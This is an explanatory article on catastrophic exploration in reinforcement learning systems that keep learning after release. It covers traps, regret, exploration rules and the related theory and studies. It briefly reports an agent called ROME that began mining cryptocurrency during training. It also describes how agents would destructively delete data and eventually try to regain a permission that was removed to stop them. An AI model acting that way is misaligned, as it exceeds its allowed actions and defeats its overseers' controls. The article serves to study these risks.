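# Catastrophic exploration in systems that learn from live deployment data

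## What it means to learn from live deployment data

Catastrophic exploration occurs when a system that learns by trial and error tries an action whose result is uncertain and causes irreparable harm. The problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Most developers finish this learning before release and then freeze the program, a practice that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call "train-then-fix" and argue against in *Position*. Some systems keep learning after release from live deployment data, which are records of what the system did to real users or equipment and what happened next. For example, a ride-hailing service can learn from which matches of driver and rider end in a completed trip, and a code editor can learn from which suggestions programmers accept.

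### The learning loop

Suppose a program manages a company's servers. Once a minute, it reads the load on every machine, the number of waiting requests and the recent error count. It then carries out one of ten operations, such as renting another machine, restarting a service, shifting traffic to a second site or deleting old files to free disk space. A minute later, monitoring software scores the outcome, adding points for requests answered on time and subtracting the rent for the machines. Training code uses that score to adjust the program, so that operations followed by high scores become more likely in similar conditions.

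In the standard vocabulary, the program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. The readings make up the state, the operation is the action, and the score is the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Updating the policy means changing these parameters.

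Researchers usually write the whole problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and d₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The function r(s, a) gives the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

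J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Discounting can give very little weight to a disaster whose effects are delayed. With γ = 0.99 and one decision a minute, a reward an hour away counts for 55 per cent of its value, and a reward a day away for about one two-millionth. If the agent deletes a file that nobody misses until the next morning, the loss barely changes J unless the penalty is enormous.

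"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Real servers break this assumption whenever something relevant is missing from the readings. For example, a disk about to fail can produce the same readings as a healthy one. Such cases can be modeled as a partially observed MDP, an extension in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the state.

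### Exploration and exploitation

The server agent starts without being told which operations work. It estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and it can exploit those estimates by taking the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. But an agent that only exploits may give up on shifting traffic after two unlucky attempts and never learn that shifting traffic works better than renting machines. So it must also explore, which means taking an action whose uncertain result can improve its estimates.

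The simplest exploration method is ε-greedy. The agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random from the full list. Suppose the server agent has ten operations, makes one decision a minute, and uses an ε of 0.05. It will then randomly pick each operation, including file deletion, about seven times a day.

Boltzmann exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where the temperature τ controls how evenly the choices spread. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this rule with ε-greedy for a pair of actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. When the estimated rewards are 1 and 9, ε-greedy takes the worse action 5 per cent of the time, while the Boltzmann rule practically never does. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, ε-greedy stays at 5 per cent, while the Boltzmann rule takes the worse action 45 per cent of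 the time. The Boltzmann rule is often more careful, but it relies entirely on the estimates to avoid harmful actions, and a harmful action that the agent has never tried has no bad reward on record to lower its estimate.

Deleting the ε from the code does not end exploration either, because many policies already choose at random, with learned probabilities, as a language model does when it samples its next word. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) separates explicit exploration, which a developer adds, from implicit exploration, which a learner gets without any addition. It cites a result that, for some problems, implicit exploration takes on the order of 1/δ² samples to come within an error δ of the best policy, while policy-gradient methods with explicit exploration simply added take on the order of 1/δ⁴. The result assumes that some policy without randomness is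 optimal.

### On-policy, online and real

Learning systems differ in which policy produced their data, whether new data keep arriving during training, and whether the environment is real or simulated. These distinctions are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) treats the first two as separate dimensions, and the third is independent of both.

On-policy learning updates a policy only from data that the same policy, or a nearly identical version, has just produced. Off-policy learning can also use data from earlier versions of the policy, human operators or other programs. The two methods can also value the same state differently. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that an on-policy method updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent actually took, exploratory or not, while an off-policy method can use the value of the best action instead. Suppose that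 in some state of the servers the best action is worth 10, and that exploration replaces it 5 per cent of the time with one worth −100. On average, the on-policy learner values the state at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The off-policy learner values it at 10, which is correct for a future agent that has stopped exploring but much too high for the present one.

In online learning, the agent keeps gathering new data during training. Offline learning uses a fixed set of records, and in the scheme of Levine and colleagues the policy is deployed only after training ends. Usage of these terms varies. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that "batch" learning sometimes means offline learning and sometimes means collecting fresh data between rounds. *Recent advances in applying deep reinforcement learning for flow control* (2023) applies "offline"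 to any algorithm that waits until the end of an episode, a single run of the task, before updating. By that usage, a live server agent that updates every night would count as offline, although it experiments on customers all day. Here, "online" and "offline" refer only to whether new data arrive during training.

A simulated environment is a program that stands in for the real one. A company can simulate its machines fairly well, but simulating the people who direct them is much harder. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give this as their reason for training a coding model on its real users in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

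The server agent could learn in any of these ways:

| Set-up | Who chose the recorded actions | New data during training | Environment | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of two years of engineers' decisions | The engineers | No | Real, but past | Offline |
| Practice in a copy of the data centre | The current policy | Yes | Simulated | Online, on-policy |
| Live control, with a store of all past experience | Every version of the policy so far | Yes | Real | Online, off-policy |
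| Live control, learning only from the latest data | The current policy | Yes | Real | Online, on-policy |

During training, exploratory actions reach customers only when the agent controls the live system. Switching a live agent from on-policy to off-policy learning changes how the training code uses the records, and reusing old records can reduce the number of new trials the agent needs. The switch does not by itself change what the agent may do to the servers.

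### Why policy gradients need fresh data

Policy-gradient methods, the family behind much of the reinforcement learning now applied to language models, directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The basic version described by Levine and colleagues runs the current policy and records what happens. For each action, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and subtracts an estimate of the usual total for that state. It then makes the actions that did better than usual more probable and the others less probable, collects new data with the updated policy, and repeats the process.

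In simplified form, with θ for the parameters and A(s, a) for how much better than normal an action turned out, the update follows the average

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π_θ(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

and the average runs over the states and actions that π_θ itself produces. That condition is what makes old data a problem. Suppose last week's policy responded to overload by restarting the service half the time and renting a machine the other half, while today's policy restarts in 10 per cent of cases and rents in 90. Restarts are five times as common in last week's records as they would be under today's policy, so an update averaged over those records gives them five times their proper weight. The records also describe the wrong mix of situations, because the old policy's restarts helped to bring those situations about.

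The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each record by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For a restart, that ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This works well for one decision, but over a chain of decisions the ratios multiply, and a hundred ratios of 1.1 have a product of about 13,800. A few runs then dominate the estimate, making it too noisy to use.

In practice, "on-policy" often means nearly on-policy. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes a training system called PipelineRL that sends new parameters to the machines generating actions while they are still in the middle of a run. But a lag of many updates is a bigger problem, and when the data come from users, developers can get fresh data only by releasing the new policy and watching it. This pushes developers towards short cycles of release and update. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*,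 by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The policy acting on users is then always the newest one, with the shortest track record, and staff have only hours to examine it.

### Catastrophe, trap, reset and regret

How much a bad trial matters depends on whether the harm can be repaired. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean "any kind of irreparable harm". Its examples include a serious medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle, a discriminatory prison sentence and risks to a whole society. A loss is catastrophic in this sense if later good performance cannot make up for it, whatever its size. An outage that costs a large retailer a million dollars may not qualify, because a month of better service could earn the money back. Deleting the only copy of a small clinic's patient records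 is a catastrophe, even if the records had no market value.

The definition does not specify whose loss counts. A crash that is an expense to the owner of a large fleet may cause permanent harm to an injured passenger. A reward function written by the fleet owner will tend to count the crash as an expense.

Irreparable losses also have to be scored differently from ordinary rewards, which add up, so that a good day offsets a bad one. Plaut and colleagues let the payoff at each step be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiply the payoffs to get the probability of avoiding it throughout. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 each day has an average score that looks close to perfect, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand days is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

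Three more terms recur in the theory.

A trap is a state from which no later actions can lead back to good long-run results. The server agent is in a trap once it has destroyed both the company's original data and its last backup.

A reset returns the environment to a starting state, whatever the agent did before. Unlike a video game or a simulator, a live data centre has no reset after each episode.

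Regret is how much more reward a reference policy would have received than the learner did. The reference is often the best possible policy, but Plaut and colleagues use a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that the learner can ask to choose an action.

Most guarantees for online learners concern regret, and the usual goal is for average regret per step to approach zero over time. Any single loss, however large, shrinks to nothing when averaged over enough steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that this goal implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible. In a bandit problem, the simplest setting for studying exploration, an action earns a reward and leaves the environment unchanged, so a badly chosen advertisement loses only one click. Theories of full reinforcement learning let actions change the environment, but typically assume either that every change is reversible or that the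 environment resets at the end of each episode. Behdin and colleagues, who favour learning after release, concede that deployed systems can rarely reset or revisit states. Without some such assumption, a learner that relies on trial and error alone cannot rule out traps, or states it can't recover from, as later proofs make precise.

### Where the concern comes from

Researchers worried about harm during learning before the current interest in AI safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) covered decades of work, much of it on robots and model helicopters that were expensive to crash. It defined the field as learning policies that maximise expected return where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter during learning, deployment or both. It divided the field into methods that change what the learner optimises, for instance the worst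 case instead of the average, and methods that change how it explores, and it noted that most exploration methods ignore risk. The term "safe exploration" was already in use before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It was one of the survey's keywords, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, cites a 2014 work by Pecka and Svoboda for the problem. *Concrete Problems* made safe exploration one item on a research agenda for AI safety and warned that a badly chosen action may destroy an agent or leave it in a state it cannot escape. It also called the problem arguably the most studied of those on its list.

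## How exploration produces very large losses

Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 actions, one of which is catastrophic, and explores by the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.01. Each decision then has a 0.01 × 0.001 chance, or one in 100,000, of causing a catastrophe. Over a million decisions the developer should expect ten catastrophes, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. This assumes that the greedy action is always safe, so all ten come from exploration, and that the system keeps running after each catastrophe.

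Many developers lower ε as the agent gains experience. If ε = 1/t at decision t, the expected number of exploratory steps in a million decisions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, or about 14, with half of them expected in roughly the first 750 decisions. The expected number of catastrophes drops to 0.014.

This safety limits what the agent learns. Fourteen random trials can cover at most 14 of the 1,000 actions, so an agent that starts with a mediocre favourite will probably keep it. More time may not help. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that this schedule can miss effects that appear more and more rarely. Suppose an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at those steps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These probabilities add up to one, so even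 in an endless life the agent would explore at only one of those steps on average. A slower decline in ε would catch this opportunity but could still miss rarer ones, and it would bring back some of the catastrophes.

### Sampling, bonuses and optimism

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes most of a language model's exploration during training to random sampling of tokens, the word fragments that make up its output. Developers use the sampling temperature and a bonus for entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to adjust how varied the samples are.

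Small changes in these settings can greatly affect how often rare mistakes happen. Suppose an agent is typing a command to empty a folder, and at one token it gives probability 0.9999 to the cache folder and 0.0001 to the folder with all the customer files. A temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to one. Raising τ from 1 to 1.5 makes the wrong folder more than twenty times as likely, at about 0.2 per cent. Long tasks also increase the risk, because even at τ = 1, an agent that samples 1,000 such tokens has a 9.5 per cent chance of making at least one mistake.

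An entropy bonus changes the agent's training objective from the reward alone to the reward plus β times the policy's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. As an action's probability approaches zero, the entropy gained per unit of added probability grows without limit, so the best policy under this objective gives every action some probability. For a single decision, this policy is the Boltzmann rule with temperature β. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, add that too strong an incentive for entropy can lead an agent to varied behaviour unrelated to its task.

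Other bonuses reward novelty directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several that researchers have tried on language models, including scores for semantic novelty and for outputs that a second network predicts poorly. A pure novelty bonus can also reward wrecking a database, because the result is novel and the bonus has no term that penalizes damage.

Optimistic methods seek out untried actions on purpose. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, picks the action with the highest value of

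estimate + c √(ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c sets the strength of the bonus. For an untried action n is zero and the bonus is infinite. A UCB agent that keeps meeting the same situation with 1,000 actions will therefore try every one of them, including the catastrophic one, in its first 1,000 decisions. The ε-greedy agent above takes 100,000 decisions on average to do the same damage.

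Thompson sampling explores by drawing hypotheses at random instead of adding a bonus. In the version that Cohen and colleagues describe, the agent assigns a probability to each possible account of its environment, draws one account with that probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Suppose the server agent is 99 per cent sure that clearing a certain archive destroys the company's only backup, and gives 1 per cent to the hypothesis that clearing it harmlessly frees space. It will clear the archive in about one draw in 100, and if it gets no new evidence, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 draws is 63 per cent. The size of the loss doesn't affect the draw, whereas an agent that maximised expected reward would take the loss into account and leave the archive alone.

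Cohen and colleagues also examine agents that choose whichever trial they expect to change their beliefs most. They conclude that these agents, like the Thompson sampler, end up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Updates that reach beyond the data

A learner can also take a new action without choosing randomly. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that fits the latest records also changes what the policy does in situations that no record covers.

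A toy policy with one parameter shows the size of the effect. Let the log-odds that the server agent deletes old files be w·x − 5, where x is disk usage above 50 per cent, in tens of percentage points. Training on records of disks between 50 and 70 per cent full, on which deletion worked well, raises w from 0.5 to 1.5. The probability of deletion rises from 2 to 12 per cent on a disk that is 70 per cent full, and from 8 to 92 per cent on a completely full disk, although the agent has never seen one. If the disk is full because a backup is still writing to it, the agent will now very probably delete files during the backup. Lowering ε would not have prevented this, because deletion has become the greedy action.

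### What makes the losses large

A rare loss can be missing from a learner's average for a long time. Suppose deleting a certain kind of file earns 1 point 9,999 times out of 10,000 and loses a million points the other time. The true average is about −99. After 1,000 trials, though, about 90% of learners will not have seen the loss and will have recorded an average of exactly 1. Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare events account for much of the total. A learner that compares averages will choose the action more often the longer it goes without seeing the loss.

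Delayed feedback lets the agent repeat a mistake before anyone notices it. If the server agent makes one decision a minute and customers take a day to discover a missing file, it makes 1,440 more decisions before the first complaint. If one in every 20 decisions is a deletion, 72 of those are deletions. When the complaint arrives, training code that credits recent actions may lower the probability of whatever the agent had just done, which could be a harmless restart. Even instant feedback can't change the agent's policy until the next update, because its parameters stay the same until then.

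Many deployed systems run as thousands of copies of one policy. At one decision a minute, a single agent takes almost two years to make a million decisions, but ten thousand copies take 100 minutes. The ten catastrophes in the opening example would then happen within those 100 minutes. A falling ε gives less protection than it seems to if each copy starts its own schedule. With a thousand copies making a million decisions each, the expected number of catastrophes rises back to 14. Unlike random slips, which affect different customers at different times, a mistake in the shared policy can affect all of them at once. If an update makes deletion the preferred response to a full disk, every copy with a full disk deletes files in the same minute.

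The policy also affects what data it learns from next. A ride-hailing service that sends drivers on a risky shortcut collects many records of the shortcut and few of the alternatives. Passengers who are frightened by the shortcut may stop using the service. Later records then come mostly from passengers who did not mind it, so measured satisfaction can rise while the danger stays the same.

### Cliff walking

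Some of this harm comes from a learner that values its actions as though it would never take a random exploratory step. The standard illustration is cliff walking, a grid game in which the agent must cross from one bottom corner to the other, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also returns it to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, while a detour along the top row takes 17.

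Two classic learning rules settle on different routes. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they move the relevant entry towards a target:

| Rule | Target after reward r and next state s′ |
|---|---|
| Q-learning (off-policy) | r + γ · the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ |
| SARSA (on-policy) | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent takes next |

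SARSA is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. Its table therefore includes the losses from exploratory actions, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its values converge to those of the ε-greedy policy the agent is following. As a result, SARSA learns a route further from the edge. Q-learning leaves those losses out, so it learns the route along the edge and keeps falling off as long as it explores.

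SARSA scores better than Q-learning on average during training. With ε = 0.1 and four possible directions, each step along the edge carries a 2.5 per cent chance of a random move into the cliff. Over ten such steps, the chance of a fall is 22 per cent, which loses 22 points on average, while the longer route along the top row loses four extra points. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses ε = 0.3, which raises the chance of a fall along the edge above 50 per cent. There too, SARSA learns a path away from the cliff, while Q-learning learns one beside it.

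This does not make on-policy learning safe in general. SARSA learns where the cliff is by falling off it, and it can keep learning only because the game returns it to the start. Its caution also depends on its own random moves. If ε shrinks to zero on a suitable schedule, SARSA converges to the optimal values, according to the economics survey, and those values lead it back to the edge. A robot trained without gusts of wind or wheel slip would take that route and could fall if either occurred. SARSA's table also gives it a protection that most current systems lack. Each square has its own entry, so nothing the agent learns elsewhere on the grid can directly overwrite the entry for a square beside the cliff.

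### Punishment arrives late and fades

A penalty can only follow a catastrophe, so a learner without other information must cause the harm at least once to learn from it. Making the penalty heavier therefore does not solve the problem when even one catastrophe would cause an irreparable loss.

Penalties may also fail to prevent later catastrophes, as Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which runs Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A DQN usually trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Suppose the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps and the agent has learned to avoid some disaster. After 100,000 safe steps, the buffer contains no record of the disaster, however large the penalty was. The network then trains only on safe records,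 which do nothing to keep its estimates for the dangerous states low. The policy can drift back towards those states until another disaster teaches the agent to avoid them again. Keeping every record doesn't solve the problem, because the disasters become a vanishing share of the training data. An on-policy learner that discards each batch after use retains even less data about past disasters.

The clearest demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player moves along a slope between positions 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, with some random noise. The reward equals the player's height, which increases to the right, but a player who goes past position 1 falls off and the episode ends. A good policy climbs to a certain height and steps back whenever it gets too close to the drop. The DQN learned such a policy quickly, but with further training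 it began to move right all the time and kept falling off. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN continued to have catastrophes at a constant rate. These are toy problems and small networks, but rewards that increase up to the edge of a catastrophe are common in practice. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave until it cuts the customer.

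Training more often on the recorded catastrophes did not help, but adding a second network, the fear model, did. It learns from a permanent store of "danger" states, which occur within a few steps before a catastrophe, and an equal number of safe states. The fear model estimates the probability F that a catastrophe is near, and the training code subtracts λF from the target for any action leading to that state. With a danger zone of five steps and λ = 40, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a zone of 20 steps, because with a short zone the warning sometimes came too late for the agent to recover. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model, the method lowers average reward by at most λ times the probability that the best policy enters the danger zone.

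The method helps the agent retain what it learns from catastrophes, but the agent must still cause one first, because the danger store is empty until then. The method also had mixed results in harder games. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fearful agent scored more points than the plain DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. In another experiment with Atari games, agents that received penalties but no human intervention also kept causing catastrophes.

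### How language-model agents explore

Studies from 2026 find that many language-model agents explore too little to do their tasks well. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution in a hidden environment. In one task, the model uncovers the nodes of a tree one at a time. Some branches offer good rewards early and then level off, while the best branches start low and climb steadily. With 48 queries, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting reached 63 per cent of the maximum reward. A few lines of code that chose nodes at random, with a preference for promising ones, reached 96 per cent. The models tended to pick a branch and follow it to the end.

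Splitting GPT-5's 48 queries among four independent attempts and keeping the best result raised its score to 94 per cent. A single attempt could have made all the same queries, so the improvement suggests that early commitment was the problem. Regular summaries of what the model had and had not yet tried also helped, though they were tested only on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Newer models still show some of this habit. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, set in an office, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. The agents learned from records of earlier rounds while their parameters stayed fixed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score of any agent, at 80.1, and GPT-6 Astra reached 76.2. The top human result was 84.3. The best human players varied their strategies more and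 repeated themselves less, whereas agents sometimes stopped searching once a strategy partly worked. Across all rounds, however, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0, compared with 53.5 for the top human.

Part of the cause may be the way developers train agents. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes the problem to training that rewards agents for finishing a task in as few steps as possible. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more directly. They put agents in three simulated environments with no task and up to 100 steps, then measured what share of a list of places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent. The small open model Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent, which fell to 18.8 per cent after reinforcement learning on task success alone.

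Ye and colleagues then alternated ordinary training with sessions that rewarded discovery. Qwen3-4B's average task success was 73.9 per cent with task-only training, 77.2 per cent with alternating training, and 79.5 per cent when the agent could also look around before starting. In one comparison of failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4 to 24.9 per cent. Dupty and colleagues instead penalise repetition, subtracting points whenever an action produces an observation that the agent has already seen in that episode. They report higher success and fewer invalid or repeated actions than earlier methods.

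The safety of exploration depends heavily on which actions the agent uses to explore. Reading a configuration file and deleting it can both reveal what the file was for. The discovery reward of Ye and colleagues counts what the agent has found and subtracts nothing for damage, and the penalty of Dupty and colleagues does not account for damage either. That is reasonable in a simulated household that resets after each attempt, but on a live server the same rewards could favour a destructive test over another harmless look. Agents that explore too little are also unsafe. They act on guesses they could have checked, and they can still stumble on harmful behaviour, as ROME, an agent built by researchers at Alibaba, did when it began mining cryptocurrency during training.

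More exploration does not reliably improve performance, either. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) added undirected exploration to agents that operate Android phone apps, and success fell in eight of the twelve combinations of four training methods and three model sizes. Their own method rewards an exploratory step only if the new information should make later success more likely, and discounts that benefit for the two steps needed to gather and use the information. Agents trained this way explored mainly when uncertain and outperformed existing methods by 20 to 60 per cent.

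## Why a learner cannot rule out catastrophe by itself

No exploration rule can prevent the losses in the last section in general. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two tiny environments. In environment 1, the agent earns 1 point every time it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap and earns 0 forever. Environment 2 is the same, but with a and b swapped.

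Before its first action, the learner has no data to distinguish the two environments, so it must choose action a with the same probability q in both. Over T steps, its expected score is at most qT points in environment 1 and at most (1 − q)T in environment 2. At least one of these bounds is no more than T/2. A policy that knew the environment would earn T points, so in the worse environment the learner's expected regret is at least T/2, or one half per step, however long it runs.

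A learner that chooses its first action by coin toss, and repeats that action if it is rewarded, earns exactly half the achievable reward on average in both environments. A learner that doesn't randomize earns nothing in one of them. More computing power would not help, because before acting the learner has no evidence about which environment it is in. The first action reveals this, but half the time the coin-tossing learner is already in the trap.

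The server agent could face this problem when it has to wipe one of two storage volumes to keep the service running. One volume contains scratch files and the other contains the company's only backup, and the agent can't tell from their names which is which.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a very similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An untried action could be either one, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. The underlying result, that traps make worst-case regret grow in proportion to time, is older. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) credits it to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

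### What the usual guarantees assume

Many learning algorithms have proofs of low regret. These proofs avoid the problem of the mirrored environments by assuming that the effects of mistakes are temporary, or by not counting the lasting effects.

Periodic resets are the simplest such assumption. Suppose the mirrored environments reset every 1,000 steps, so that a million steps contain 1,000 episodes. A learner that starts with the wrong action loses the first episode and gets the other 999 right, which gives it an average regret of 0.001.

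Other proofs don't need resets but assume that the agent can always find its way back. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) defines a communicating MDP as one in which some policy leads from any state to any other. Its regret bound covers a slightly broader class, which also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Regret also depends on how long it takes to get back. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on worst-case regret of order √(DSAT), for S states, A actions and T steps, where D is the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. Quadrupling D doubles this bound, and a trap makes D infinite.

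The remaining approach changes the definition of regret. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes a game in which the player's first action decides all later losses. Suppose the player first chooses left or right with equal probability. After left, the player loses 1 point in every later round, and after right, the player loses nothing. Over a million rounds, the player loses about 500,000 points on average. Standard regret compares each action with the best alternative in that round, given everything the player has already done. Both actions lose the same number of points in any given round, so the player's standard regret is zero.

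Arora and colleagues propose a stricter measure, policy regret, which compares the player's losses with those of someone who had played differently from the start. Policy regret in this game is about 500,000. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds) against every opponent with unlimited memory. Sublinear policy regret is possible if losses depend only on the player's last few actions, because a mistake then affects losses for only a few rounds.

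Some work on episodic learning also leaves out the harm done by earlier mistakes. It compares the learner with the best policy starting from wherever previous episodes have left it, so a learner that fell into a trap last week can have no regret this week. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work in sufficiently general environments.

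Experiments agree with the theory. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested learners on a hazard that pulls the agent inwards, making it progressively harder to escape. Learners with resets stayed stable, but every method without resets ended up in the trap increasingly often, including methods designed for safety and methods that learn a separate policy for returning to the start. The return policies worked while escape was easy, but no policy could get the agent out once the pull exceeded the force the agent could produce.

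### Low average regret and many disasters

Regret can be sublinear while disasters continue, even when it counts every loss from the start. Suppose a system keeps running after each disaster, and disasters happen at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, each causing a loss of 1,000 points. The first million steps contain 1,000 disasters, so average regret is 1 point per step. After 100 million steps there have been 10,000 disasters, but the average has fallen to 0.1. If the pattern continues, the average tends to zero while the number of disasters grows without limit. The same would be true if each loss were a thousand times larger. A single mistake makes regret linear only if it keeps reducing reward at every later step, as a trap does.

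Plaut and colleagues therefore set a stricter target, requiring the total risk of catastrophe over a run to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. To meet it, a learner must be more careful at each step of a long run than at each step of a short one. With a risk of 1/T at each of T steps, the average risk tends to zero, but the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at about 63 per cent. With a risk of 1/T^1.5 per step, the total risk is about 1/√T, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 steps and 0.1 per cent for a million.

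### Agents that must try everything

A learner that can't guarantee low regret might still guarantee that it will eventually do as well as its situation allows, a weaker goal called asymptotic optimality. Let V* be the highest expected future reward still possible given what has already happened, and V^π the expected future reward under the learner's policy, both discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Strong asymptotic optimality requires V* − V^π to approach zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the average difference over time. With two slot machines, a strongly optimal learner's probability of choosing the worse one must fall to zero, while a weakly optimal learner may keep choosing it forever, as long as it does so ever more rarely.

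An agent caught in a trap where every action earns nothing automatically meets the goal of asymptotic optimality, because all its choices are equally good. Leike and colleagues warn that this goal gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore them, in case one contains a treasure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis, adopts Toby Ord's summary: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

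Cohen and colleagues also proved a more general result than their conclusion about several exploring agents in the last section. Their theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that in the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. The agent can still receive maximal rewards occasionally, even infinitely many times. Without this assumption, an agent already receiving near-maximal reward might have no reason to explore further.

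The proof first shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. The argument covers any routine that a program could carry out, such as wiping a particular disk and restarting, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the routine in that situation five times and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt, then give maximal reward forever.

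The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. In the second environment, the agent could achieve a value of 1 every time the situation recurs, but its actual value stays below 1 by an amount that does not shrink to zero. So it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument works for any other number of attempts, so the agent must try the routine infinitely often.

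To prove the theorem, suppose a routine has at least a probability ε of causing an event each time the agent carries it out, and the agent keeps getting the chance to do so. After n separate attempts, the probability that the event has still not happened is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000 attempts. Since the attempts never stop, the event happens with probability 1. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with any fixed probability, however small. Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same result for weakly optimal agents, but only for opportunities that come up in a lasting fraction of all steps.

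If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated", because an advanced agent with real power over the world would normally be able to do something fatal. For example, an autopilot that cannot crash the plane has probably lost control of it. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, because the theorem covers every event.

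Making a narrower event inaccessible can prevent it while leaving the agent able to do the rest of its job. For example, the theorem also applies to deleting the last backup, and an administrator can make that event inaccessible by removing the agent's permission to delete backups. This works only if no routine available to the agent could regain the permission, since the agent would eventually try that too.

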